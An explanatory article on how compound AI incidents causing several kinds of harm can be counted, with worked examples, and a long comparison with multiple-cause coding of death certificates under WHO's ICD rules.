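# Counting AI incidents that cause several kinds of harm

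## What a compound AI incident is and how it can be counted

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a chatbot giving one user's address to another. Several public databases collect these events, mostly from news reports. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled three of the databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Governments, companies and researchers want to use such databases to track trends. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe.

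Many AI incidents are compound, meaning that they cause two or more kinds of harm. If a leak of personal data lets a thief empty bank accounts, for example, the victims lose both privacy and money. A database that allows only one category per incident must leave one of those harms out of its totals. The choice can change which kind of harm seems to be growing and which ranks first, even if every record is correct.

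### Two definitions of an AI incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which went public in November 2020, is the work of many people and organisations under the Responsible AI Collaborative. It defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, take "implicated" to mean that the system played an important role in the chain of events, though not necessarily the only one. Their practical test is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The word "alleged" reflects the editors' practice of recording what sources report without ruling on every factual claim.

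The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, builds its definition around a list of harms. In the wording of Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction of one, leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four harms:

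- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The AIID and the OECD classify near misses differently. Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank clerk stops the victim's transfer. The AIID would count this as an incident, because only an outside intervention prevented the loss, but the OECD would count it as a hazard unless the victim suffered some other harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions from databases, international bodies and legislatures and finds the same split. Most policy definitions, including the European Union's narrower one for a "serious incident", require harm that has happened, while others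 include harm that could have happened. The wider definitions complicate any count by type of harm, because coders have to label a near miss with a harm nobody suffered.

Perset and Aranda note that one incident may result in several types of harm, and they list seven: physical, psychological, reputational, economic or financial, environmental, harm to the public interest, and harm to human or fundamental rights. This list does not correspond exactly to the four harms in their definition. A crash that injures a driver and leaves her terrified of cars causes one harm under the definition, where health includes mental health, but two under the list, physical and psychological. Whether an incident is compound therefore depends on the taxonomy, the fixed set of defined categories into which coders sort incidents. Any claim such as "a third of incidents are compound" needs to name the taxonomy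 used.

Overlapping definitions can also lead a coder to record one kind of harm as two. For example, Perset and Aranda say that copyright violations may fall under both the rights clause and the property clause, depending on the right at stake.

### Harm, risk and cause

Harm type is the damage done, such as injury or financial loss, and risk type is the kind of danger that produced it, such as fraud or system failure. The codebook of Allmendinger and colleagues keeps them in separate fields. Coders enter every harm type that the material shows to have occurred, but choose only one primary risk type. In one of their cases, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon site in December 2018, putting 24 workers in hospital. The harm type is physical injury, and the risk type is a lack of capability or robustness.

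Neither label explains why the robot hit the can, but other taxonomies classify the causes of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe one called Goals, Methods, and Failures, in which coders record the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that caused the incident, and mark each entry as known or potential.

A single risk type can produce several harm types, so an incident with one risk type may still be compound. Different risk types can also produce the same harm type. For example, a voice-cloning scam and a faulty trading program can both cause financial loss. Published taxonomies do not always separate risk types from harm types. Sidhu and colleagues class the domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a widely used list of seven domains and 24 subdomains, as a taxonomy of harm, while Allmendinger and colleagues use its subdomains as risk types. Both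 readings are possible because the list includes dangers, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and kinds of damage, such as "environmental harm".

### What to treat as one incident

Every count of AI incidents by type of harm depends on what is treated as one incident and which categories it is given. Disputes tend to be about the categories, but what is treated as one incident can matter as much.

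The AIID separates reports from incidents. If a local paper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later opens an inquiry, the inquiry is attached to the same incident as a further report or a response. Repeated failures are harder to count. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) imagined that every misidentification by a facial recognition system at a checkpoint came to light, and asked whether each should be a separate incident. They expected that separate entries would soon overwhelm editors, and proposed the "variant", a lighter kind of entry for an event with the same system, the same causative factors and similar harms as a known incident.

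Long-running cases have no obvious boundaries. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) could not say exactly when the incident began or ended, and they describe a tension between recording one umbrella event and recording one incident per family. The AIID's current guide accepts some overlap between records. For example, a disinformation campaign and one deepfake within it may each have a record if both are useful for retrieval. A harm from that deepfake can then be counted twice in the totals, even when every record carries only one label.

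The unit of counting also affects the number of compound incidents. Suppose one article reports a data leak and another reports the thefts that followed. If editors merge the two records, they get one compound incident. Otherwise they get two incidents with one harm each. Counting every harm gives one privacy harm and one financial harm either way. Counting one label per incident gives both harms if the records stay separate but only one if they are merged, even when the merge is correct. Allmendinger and colleagues instructed the large language model they used as a coder to keep records separate in unclear cases, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge removes an incident.

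Records also differ enormously in how much harm they cover, so the number of records is a very poor guide to the amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each about one suicide. For 2025 they found 12, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries that summarised figures for whole platforms.

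Sidhu and colleagues list the unit of counting among the field's open problems. Nobody has settled when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm that one model causes to many people across many deployments.

### The counting rules

Suppose editors have decided what counts as one incident and have $N$ incidents in a given year. The taxonomy has $K$ harm types, and $x_{ik}$ equals 1 if incident $i$ caused harm type $k$ and 0 otherwise. Every incident caused at least one type of harm.

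Single-label coding gives each incident exactly one category, its primary label $p_i$. The count for harm $k$ is the number of incidents with that label:

$$P_k = \#\{\,i : p_i = k\,\}, \qquad \sum_k P_k = N.$$

When a compound incident must be given a single value, the coder needs a rule for choosing among several candidates. The rule may be a fixed order of precedence, in which, for example, injury always takes precedence over financial loss. It may instead require the coder to judge emphasis. Where a field allows only one value, Allmendinger and colleagues generally ask for the one on which the source material centres. The rule may also depend on how closely each candidate is connected to the harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives each incident one primary failure mode, defined as the mechanism most directly implicated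 in the reported harm.

Multi-label coding gives each incident every category that applies. The simplest total it allows is the any-mention count, the number of incidents in which a harm occurs at all:

$$A_k = \sum_i x_{ik}, \qquad \sum_k A_k = N\bar{m},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average number of harms per incident. As soon as one incident is compound, $\bar{m}$ exceeds 1 and the column adds up to more than the number of incidents.

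A fractional count keeps every harm and still adds up. Each incident is worth one in total, and weights $w_{ik}$ divide it among its harms:

$$F_k = \sum_i w_{ik}, \qquad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1 \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_k F_k = N.$$

A harm that did not occur gets weight zero. With equal weights, an incident with two harms adds one half to the count for each. The weights don't have to be equal, and researchers who have applied weights to deaths with several causes have also had to choose them. A drawback of equal weights is that the weight of one harm depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the others. If a privacy category is split in two and a data leak falls under both, the weight of the leak's financial loss drops from a half to a third, even though the victims lost the same amount of money.

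The last option is to count whole combinations. Let $C_S$ be the number of incidents whose harms are exactly the set $S$, so that "privacy and financial" is counted separately from "privacy only". These counts keep the most information, since the any-mention and equal-fraction counts can be calculated from them, as can the primary-label counts under any fixed order of precedence. The drawback is the number of categories. $K$ harm types allow $2^K - 1$ combinations, which is 127 for the OECD's seven types. A collection of 1,500 incidents would average about 12 per combination, and many combinations would have none.

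Counting pairs of harms is a workable compromise. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) lets the groups harmed in AIID incidents overlap and uses the Jaccard index to measure how often two groups appear together. The index is the number of incidents that involve both groups divided by the number that involve at least one. It also works for pairs of harms.

### A two-year example

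The counting rules can give different results even with only two kinds of harm, as an invented example shows. In year 1, a database records 6 incidents with only financial harm, 2 with only privacy harm and 2 with both. In year 2, it records 4, 2 and 6 respectively, so the number of incidents rises from 10 to 12.

| Counting rule | Financial, year 1 | Financial, year 2 | Privacy, year 1 | Privacy, year 2 | Column total, year 1 | Column total, year 2 |
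|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary label, financial takes precedence | 8 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Primary label, privacy takes precedence | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Any-mention | 8 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Equal fractions | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 12 |

If financial harm takes precedence, the privacy count stays at 2 in both years, although the number of incidents with a privacy harm doubled from 4 to 8. If privacy harm takes precedence, the financial count falls by a third, from 6 to 4, although more incidents involved financial harm in year 2. The order of precedence also reverses the year 2 ranking, with financial harm ahead by 10 to 2 in the first case and behind by 4 to 8 in the second. Dividing each incident equally among its harms gives privacy harm a count of 3 and then 5, and financial harm a count of 7 in both years. Depending on the counting method, the financial count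 from the same 22 records rises by a quarter, stays level or falls by a third.

The any-mention line is easy to misread. Mentions rose by 50%, from 12 to 18, while incidents rose by 20%, from 10 to 12, because the average number of harms per incident went from 1.2 to 1.5. A headline that AI harms were up by half would be true of mentions, but most readers would take it to be about incidents. The Jaccard index shows how much more often the two harms occurred together. It rose from 0.2 to 0.5, as incidents with both harms went from 2 of 10 to 6 of 12.

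### Captured share

A general result lies behind the example. Call the captured share of harm $k$ the fraction of all incidents with that harm that carry it as their primary label:

$$s_k = \frac{P_k}{A_k}.$$

Then $P_k = s_k A_k$ in each year, provided that coders only ever choose a primary label from among the harms that occurred. Dividing year 2 by year 1 gives

$$\frac{P_k^{(2)}}{P_k^{(1)}} = \frac{A_k^{(2)}}{A_k^{(1)}} \times \frac{s_k^{(2)}}{s_k^{(1)}}.$$

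Measured growth equals any-mention growth multiplied by the change in captured share. With financial harm first, the captured share of privacy halves from 2/4 to 2/8 while its any-mention count doubles, so its measured count stays the same. With privacy first, the captured share of financial harm falls from 6/8 to 4/10, a factor of 0.533. Its any-mention count grows by a factor of 1.25, so financial harm appears to fall by a third (1.25 × 0.533 ≈ 0.667).

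A single-label trend is therefore sound only if the captured share is stable, even if that share is low. A database that consistently captured 30% of privacy harms would understate their number but show their growth correctly. Small changes in the share cause limited error. If it falls from 50% to 45%, a true doubling appears as 80% growth. Rankings have a stricter requirement. Because they compare different harms in the same year, the captured shares must be roughly equal across harms. A fixed order of precedence tends to make the shares unequal, because the harm at the top always has a captured share of 1, while each lower harm is counted only in incidents where no higher harm occurred.

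Mengesha and colleagues note that, for incident data in general, stable biases cancel when analysts compare two periods, assuming a fixed measurement protocol. This is a good reason to trust trends over levels, but a fixed selection rule does not guarantee a stable bias. In the example, the rule never changes, yet the captured share halves because more incidents became compound. Analysts can check whether the bias is stable by coding every harm for a sample of incidents from each year and computing the captured share.

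Even a perfectly measured any-mention trend covers only recorded incidents. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts mix how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI systems, and how often each use does harm. No counting rule for compound incidents can separate these factors. In their estimates for the United States, conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations in which users sought support about self-harm or suicidal thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half.

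### One label or several

Single labels are still used for good reason. Each incident is counted once, so the category totals add up to the number of incidents and the percentages add up to 100. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data on 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which assigns each incident to one of seven domains. The largest, malicious actors, has 567 incidents (38%), and the smallest, socioeconomic and environmental harms, has 24. With any-mention counts, "38% of incidents" and "38% of mentions" are different claims, and people will confuse them.

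Multi-label coding is also harder for coders. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, and that intangible harms were especially hard to pin down. Secondary harms are often intangible. Reports of a fraud will show that the victim lost money, for example, but may not mention her distress. Coders will also tend to find more harms in an incident with thirty articles attached than in the same incident with one. Any-mention counts can therefore rise because incidents received more coverage. Primary labels are less affected, since the main harm is usually in the first report.

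These are strong arguments for publishing a single-label table, but weak reasons to record only one label. If a coder records every harm and marks one as primary, anyone can produce the simple table from the full record, whereas recovering the other harms from a single label means rereading the sources. Some databases already record more than a headline category. The MIT tracker data, for example, has 30 severity ratings per incident, covering different harms and whether each was direct, indirect or inferred. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* records at most one harm to the individual child and one to a population or institution. This is enough to count how often individual and wider harms occur together, but if one deepfake causes a child two individual harms, such as sexual harm and extortion, one of them is left out.

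Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a taxonomy of incidents can be mutually exclusive (no incident fits two categories) and collectively exhaustive (every incident fits one) without becoming too coarse to be informative. Compound incidents are a large part of the difficulty. Sharper definitions can determine where a given piece of damage belongs, for instance by assigning every copyright violation to property, but one event can still do two kinds of damage. Merging privacy and financial harm into "harm to individuals" would put all 22 incidents in the example into one category, but it would hide which of them caused both kinds of harm. Treating each combination of harms as its own category would make the taxonomy exclusive and exhaustive, but would require 127 categories.

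Sidhu and colleagues find it acceptable in principle to have several taxonomies. Conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction because legal duties depend on them, but a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms describe different aspects of an incident, so a database can use both. The AIID hosts several taxonomies, though nobody has applied any one of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues worry more that categories need revision as the technology changes, and that each revision breaks comparability with earlier years. Under single-label coding, a category added halfway through a series also takes primary labels from neighbouring categories, so their captured shares drop from the date of the revision.

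## Death certificates: one underlying cause or every cause

People often die with several diseases, so mortality statisticians had to handle records listing several conditions long before anyone kept lists of AI incidents. Usually, a doctor records every condition that led or contributed to a death. Coders then apply fixed rules to choose one, the underlying cause of death, for the main statistics. The other conditions stay on file, so researchers can measure what the underlying cause alone leaves out.

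The World Health Organization (WHO) sets the rules for coding causes of death as part of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a system of codes for diseases, injuries and their external causes. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) explains how to code a death under the latest edition, ICD-11. The French, Australian and Swedish studies discussed below used data coded under the previous edition, ICD-10, whose rules are similar.

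### What the doctor records

The international form of the death certificate has two parts. Part I is for the sequence of conditions that led directly to death. The doctor enters the final condition on line (a), its cause on line (b), the cause of that on line (c), and so on for up to four lines. Part II is for other significant conditions that contributed to the death but did not belong to the sequence. The doctor also notes how long the person had each condition.

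The second edition of ICD-10's Volume 2, WHO's older manual for coders, gives an example with four steps. A woman's breast cancer spreads to her thigh bone. She then has a bone fracture, followed by a blood clot in the lung that kills her. The clot goes on line (a) of the certificate and the breast cancer on line (d).

In 1967, WHO's governing assembly defined causes of death as all the diseases, conditions and injuries that resulted in or contributed to a death, to stop doctors from entering some conditions and leaving out others. WHO forbids software from offering doctors lists or prompts, because these limit the range of diagnoses. Doctors write the causes in their own words, and assigning codes is a separate job. Countries rarely alter the death certificate, since changing it means amending national laws and information systems. According to WHO's *Cause of death* page, the 2016 update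 to the form was the first in more than 50 years.

### How coders select the underlying cause

One of the worked certificates in the ICD-11 guide lists four conditions:

- Part I (a): cerebrovascular infarction (a stroke caused by a blocked blood vessel)
- Part I (b): atherosclerosis (narrowed, hardened arteries)
- Part I (c): hypertension (high blood pressure)
- Part II: myocardial infarction (a heart attack)

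The coder first assigns a code to every condition, then looks for the starting point of the sequence in eight steps, SP1 to SP8. SP1 and SP2 deal with simpler certificates, such as those with a single condition. At SP3, the coder checks whether the first condition on the lowest used line of Part I could have caused everything above it. For example, hypertension listed below atherosclerosis and stroke becomes the tentative starting point because it can cause both. SP4 and SP5 are for certificates that fail this test.

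At SP6, the coder would replace hypertension if another condition on the certificate had obviously caused it. At SP7 and SP8, the coder would set aside vague conditions, such as respiratory failure, and conditions unlikely to kill, such as hearing loss. None of these steps applies here.

WHO defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death". On this certificate that is hypertension, but the coder must then check four modification steps, M1 to M4. Under M1, WHO tells coders to replace hypertension with stroke or ischaemic heart disease (disease of the arteries that supply the heart, including heart attacks) if the certificate mentions either. This certificate mentions both, so the coder searches Part I from the lowest used line upwards, and turns to Part II only if Part I contains no match. The stroke takes precedence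 because it is in Part I. The remaining steps, which concern more specific diagnoses, rechecks, surgery, injuries, poisoning and pregnancy, change nothing, so the death enters the statistics as a stroke.

If the doctor had put the heart attack at the top of Part I and the stroke in Part II, the same search would have classified this as a death from heart disease. Sometimes the order of words on a line changes the result. In another pair of WHO examples, a patient with heart failure and diseased coronary arteries trips on a carpet, breaks a hip and dies of pneumonia. The starting point is the fall if the doctor names the fracture and the fall first on their lines, and coronary disease if the doctor names the heart conditions first.

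Whether coders select diabetes also depends on where it appears on the certificate. When a certificate has a heart attack in Part I and diabetes in Part II, coders take the heart attack as the tentative starting point. In an example from CDC's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), the American manual, a doctor reports a stroke with pneumonia and enters diabetes alone on the lowest line of Part I. Coders select diabetes because it can lead to both.

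WHO describes most certificates as straightforward. For the rest, it acknowledged in the ICD-10 manual that the selection rules are "somewhat arbitrary", and told coders to ask the doctor for clarification where possible before applying them. A March 2026 draft of the ICD-11 guide still lists the same twelve steps.

### Why statisticians publish one cause

The main argument for recording a single underlying cause is that it helps prevent deaths. A death can be the end of a chain of events, and public health measures save lives by breaking the chain. In the ICD-10 manual, WHO reasons that the most effective aim is to stop the first cause from operating. In the earlier example, preventing the breast cancer would also have prevented the secondary cancer, the fracture and the clot, while preventing only the clot would have left the woman with advanced cancer. A table of final conditions would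 be full of clots, pneumonia and organ failure, giving health ministries little idea of which diseases to tackle.

The argument justifies choosing the start of the chain, but coders do not always choose it. In the stroke example, hypertension came first and was treatable, yet M1 removes it from the main statistics. WHO defends such modifications by arguing that a consequence can matter more for public health than the starting point. It acknowledges that the instructions aim for the most useful statistics and may look wrong to a doctor. Selecting the underlying cause is therefore partly a policy choice about which diseases to show in the main statistics.

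Keeping the rules fixed also keeps countries' figures comparable, so WHO asks countries not to correct apparent errors on their own. Under the guide, coders should still record both the underlying cause and the multiple causes, because the full set is needed to apply the selection rules correctly and allows deeper analysis later.

### Conditions that doctors often list but coders seldom select

For *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* (2022), Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues analysed 1,773,399 deaths registered between 2006 and 2017. They sorted the conditions into 136 groups and, for 2015 to 2017, compared death rates under three counting rules: underlying cause only, any mention, and weighted (a fractional count).

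The table gives deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age, with each condition's rank in brackets. The last column is the captured share, calculated here as the underlying-cause rate divided by the any-mention rate.

| Condition | Underlying cause | Any mention | Weighted | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 73.3 (1) | 135.8 (1) | 63.5 (1) | 54% |
| Lung cancer | 32.8 (4) | 35.7 (12) | 27.1 (5) | 92% |
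| Diabetes | 18.5 (7) | 64.4 (7) | 24.0 (6) | 29% |
| Renal failure | 8.5 (17) | 73.6 (5) | 15.4 (8) | 12% |
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 8.0 (18) | 52.0 (9) | 12.6 (9) | 15% |
| Hypertension | 2.2 (below 20) | 76.4 (4) | 12.5 (10) | 3% |

Doctors listed hypertension on 60,298 death certificates, 12.8% of the total, but it was the underlying cause in only about 3% of those deaths. The equivalent share was a little over 25% for diabetes, about 2% for mood disorders and about 1% for substance use.

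Because these shares differ so much, the single-cause ranking is a poor guide to how often each condition contributes to death. Lung cancer ranks far above hypertension by underlying cause, although doctors mentioned hypertension more than twice as often. But ischaemic heart disease, dementia and cerebrovascular disease (strokes and related conditions) ranked first, second and third under all three rules.

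Conditions have low captured shares for different reasons. Hypertension's share is low largely because M1 replaces it as the underlying cause with stroke or heart disease, two of its main consequences. With renal failure, coders often select the condition that caused it. CDC, for example, tells them to treat chronic kidney disease as an obvious consequence of diabetes when a certificate mentions both. The prevention argument recommends selecting the earlier cause in this way, so a low captured share is not in itself a sign of a bad rule. It does mean that the underlying-cause figure doesn't measure how many deaths involved the condition.

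The choice of count can also change a trend. Lin and Lu compared death rates from diabetes between 1987 and 2007 (cited in Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2016, *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*). The trend by underlying cause differed from the trend by multiple causes in Taiwan but not in the United States.

### Dividing each death among its causes

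Piffaretti and colleagues wanted to use every condition on the certificate without counting any death twice. They analyzed all 552,571 deaths reported in France in 2010. Certificates listed 3.4 causes on average, with a median of 3, and half listed between 2 and 4. The researchers left out codes that did not refer to diseases, such as family history and social circumstances. They also left out codes for the nature of an injury but kept codes for its external cause, such as a fall.

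They then made three fractional counts, each with different weights. Suppose certificate $i$ lists $n_i$ causes, and $u$ is the weight of the underlying cause. One count weights all causes equally, so each cause $c$ on the certificate has weight $w_{c,i} = 1/n_i$.

With the half-weight method, the underlying cause gets $u = 0.5$ and the others share the rest:

$$w_{c,i} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } c \text{ is the underlying cause} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-u}{n_i - 1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

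The Part II method also gives the underlying cause half, but divides the other half only among the $n_{II,i}$ other causes in Part II:

$$w_{c,i} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } c \text{ is the underlying cause} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } c \text{ is any other cause in Part I} \\[4pt] \dfrac{1-u}{n_{II,i}} & \text{if } c \text{ is any other cause in Part II.} \end{cases}$$

If there is nothing else to share the weight, the underlying cause keeps all of it. Ordinary mortality statistics are the special case $u = 1$. Applied to the stroke certificate, the methods give these weights:

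| Condition | Underlying cause only | Equal weights | Half-weight | Part II method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Atherosclerosis | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Hypertension | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Heart attack | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Piffaretti and colleagues preferred the Part II method because it counts only conditions outside the main chain. In their example, a patient with chronic lung disease develops respiratory failure and then pneumonia, and also has diabetes and dementia. The method gives no weight to the respiratory failure and pneumonia, because they are complications of the lung disease, and gives a quarter each to diabetes and dementia.

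To calculate a death rate for each cause, the researchers added up that cause's weights within each sex and five-year age group, divided the total by the group's population, and combined the results using a standard European population. They report how much each rate changed rather than each cause's share of all deaths, but the shares can be calculated from their figures. The next table gives these shares as percentages of the age-adjusted death rate.

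| Cause category | Underlying cause only | Equal weights | Half-weight | Part II method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (mainly cancers) | 30.8 | 19.7 | 22.8 | 28.7 |
| Circulatory diseases | 26.8 | 24.4 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| External causes (accidents, suicide, violence) | 7.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Symptoms and ill-defined causes | 6.3 | 22.1 | 18.4 | 7.2 |
| Endocrine and nutritional diseases | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
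| Mental disorders | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

In France, neoplasms rank first by underlying cause and circulatory diseases second. The Part II method keeps that order, but with equal weights neoplasms fall to third, behind circulatory diseases and ill-defined causes. This drop mostly reflects the weighting, because doctors often add vague terms to a certificate and equal weighting counts such a term as much as a tumour. Piffaretti and colleagues suggest a smaller weight for ill-defined causes and cardiac arrest.

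Under the Part II method, five categories had rates more than 20% above their underlying-cause rates: skin diseases (42%), mental disorders (34%), endocrine and nutritional diseases (33%), blood diseases (26%) and genitourinary diseases (24%). The increase for endocrine and nutritional diseases reached 48% among people in their sixties. For mental disorders, it was 40% in men and 27% in women. Rates fell by 13% for external causes and 7% for neoplasms. Coders nearly always select these two as the underlying cause when they appear, so the method added little weight to them and moved some of their weight to other causes.

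The method's results for single diseases are less reassuring. Compared with its underlying-cause rate, the rate for diabetes was 25% lower with equal weights, 9% lower with half-weights and 30% higher with the Part II method. For dementia, the rate was 33% lower, 25% lower and 12% higher, respectively. For infectious diseases, it was 22% higher, 16% higher and 14% lower. For all three, moving from equal weights to half-weights changed the size of the difference, while excluding the complications in Part I reversed its direction. The choice of which conditions could share in a death therefore affected these rates more than the choice of how large the shares should be.

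### The Australian study

Bishop and colleagues chose the Part II method for their weighted rates, with half of each death assigned to the underlying cause. They applied it to 469,658 deaths from 2015 to 2017. Weighted rates were 30% higher than underlying-cause rates for diabetes, 82% higher for renal failure and almost six times as high for hypertension. They were 13% lower for ischaemic heart disease and 17% lower for lung cancer. Suicide dropped from 9th place to 19th, although the number of suicides was the same, because other conditions on the certificates received part of the weight.

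Where weighting noticeably changed the French and Australian rates for broad groups of causes, it moved them in the same direction but by very different amounts. It raised the rate for mental disorders by 139% in Australia and 34% in France, and the rate for musculoskeletal diseases by 75% in Australia and 11% in France. Bishop and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including different lists of causes, different treatment of vague or repeated conditions, and national habits in certifying and coding. Using the same weighting formula evidently did not make the two countries' figures comparable.

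The authors found that results depended heavily on details that are easy to overlook. Their advice covers four of them:

- **The list of causes** should have a place for every condition, without overlaps, and should be fine enough to show conditions that are rarely the underlying cause. Hypertension would disappear inside a broad group for circulatory disease.
- **Ill-defined causes** add no information. The authors excluded 8,796 deaths (1.8%) whose underlying cause was ill-defined, and ignored vague terms among the other conditions. Analysts who need to keep those deaths can redistribute them among better-defined causes with a suitable statistical method.
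- **Duplicate mentions** should count once. One of their invented certificates has lung cancer as the underlying cause, with emphysema and two terms for ischaemic heart disease in Part II. Counted once, heart disease gets a quarter of the death, the same as emphysema. Counted twice, it would get a third and emphysema a sixth.
- **The choice of conditions** should follow from the question. Part II suits a study of prevention, while a study of hospital safety may need the complications in Part I, such as sepsis.

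Duplicates can distort plain totals too. In the French data, the mentions in all categories add up to about 3.4 per death, the same as the average number of causes on a certificate, so a person with two circulatory diseases adds two to the circulatory total. An any-mention count, as Bishop and colleagues use it, would count that death once.

In the Australian study, the average number of causes recorded per death rose from 3.2 in 2006 to 3.4 in 2017, and the proportion of deaths with more than four causes rose from 20.9% to 24.4%. Bishop and colleagues think this probably reflects an ageing population in which more people have several diseases.

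Record-keeping also seems to have had a large effect, judging by their figures for each type of certifier. Doctors listed an average of 3.3 causes per death in both 2006 and 2017, while the average for coroners, who certified about one death in eight, rose from 2.7 to 3.8. If coroners had stayed at 2.7, the overall average in 2017 would have been about 3.2, the same as in 2006. The authors link the coroners' increase partly to more deaths from suicide, falls and accidental poisoning, and partly to administrative changes that made more data available. A trend that counts every mention of a cause would therefore reflect changes in record-keeping as well as health over those years.

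### Objections to counting every cause

A death certificate can show that diabetes contributed to a death, but not whether it contributed a tenth or a half, so nobody can determine the right weights from it. Piffaretti and colleagues accept this, but reply that giving the underlying cause all the weight is just as subjective. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't show that a weighted table should replace the usual one. Internationally agreed rules govern the choice of underlying cause, while the weights so far come from individual research teams. Piffaretti and colleagues recommend testing several sets of weights, and both they and the Australian team would like an international agreement on which to use.

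The Part II method is meant to recover hidden risk factors, but it can miss one that the doctor judged to be part of the main sequence. On the stroke certificate, hypertension started the chain but gets a weight of zero, because M1 kept it from being selected as the underlying cause and the doctor had written it in Part I. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this problem for conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. The method also relies on doctors using the two parts correctly.

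Certifiers also differ in how many conditions they list. Bishop and colleagues cite averages of 4.0 conditions in Italy and 3.1 in France for natural deaths in 2003. They also found shorter lists for Australians aged 95 and over than for those aged 85 to 94, which could mean that certifiers were less thorough or that people who survive to 95 are healthier. Longer lists reduce each condition's share under equal weighting and inflate any-mention counts.

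Counting mentions can also make results look more certain than they are. Suppose 100 certificates list three conditions each. An analyst who treats the 300 mentions as 300 separate deaths will calculate standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.7, because precision depends on the number of independent events, and there were only 100. An any-mention count for one condition, such as diabetes, is unaffected because it includes each death only once. The error arises when an analyst pools or compares conditions as if their deaths were unrelated. Statisticians can avoid it by keeping the death as the unit of analysis, for example by resampling whole certificates when they estimate uncertainty.

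A Swedish study shows how the approaches compare in practice. For *Educational inequalities in all-cause and cause-specific mortality among people with gout* (2019), Kiadaliri, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues followed 24,877 people diagnosed with gout in southern Sweden, along with 99,504 people of the same age and sex without it. They estimated a relative index of inequality, which is roughly the death rate at the bottom of the educational scale divided by the rate at the top. Besides the underlying cause and any mention, they tried three sets of weights: 0.75 for the underlying cause, 0.5 for the underlying cause, and equal weights for all causes. These are some of the results for people with gout, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

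| Counting method | Cardiovascular | Infectious | Blood and endocrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying cause | 1.40 (1.24–1.60) | 1.14 (0.67–1.95) | 1.65 (1.07–2.55) |
| Any mention | 1.39 (1.26–1.55) | 1.36 (1.00–1.86) | 1.48 (1.21–1.81) |
| Weight 0.75 | 1.44 (1.26–1.65) | 0.76 (0.15–3.93) | 5.81 (2.30–14.65) |
| Weight 0.5 | 1.46 (1.27–1.68) | 0.76 (0.15–3.99) | 2.27 (0.17–30.32) |
| Equal weights | 1.50 (1.27–1.76) | 0.76 (0.15–3.97) | 2.26 (0.18–27.80) |

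Every method gives a similar estimate for cardiovascular disease, the underlying cause of about half the 8,133 deaths in the gout group. Estimates for less common causes vary more. The estimate for blood and endocrine diseases ranges from 1.48 to 5.81 depending on the method, and the estimate for infections changes direction, with intervals so wide that they rule out very little. In the comparison group, three of the weighted models produced no estimate.

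The any-mention intervals are the narrowest in every column. Some of that precision is real, because more deaths mention a disease than have it as their underlying cause. But Kiadaliri and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which the any-mention approach underestimated standard errors, which made intervals too narrow and p-values too low.

### How ICD-11 links several codes

Weighting reduces a list of conditions to numbers. ICD-11 also lets coders record which conditions belong together. A stem code stands for a condition and can be used alone, while extension codes add details such as the side of the body or the place of an accident. Coders can join these codes into a cluster, with a slash between stem codes and an ampersand before each extension code.

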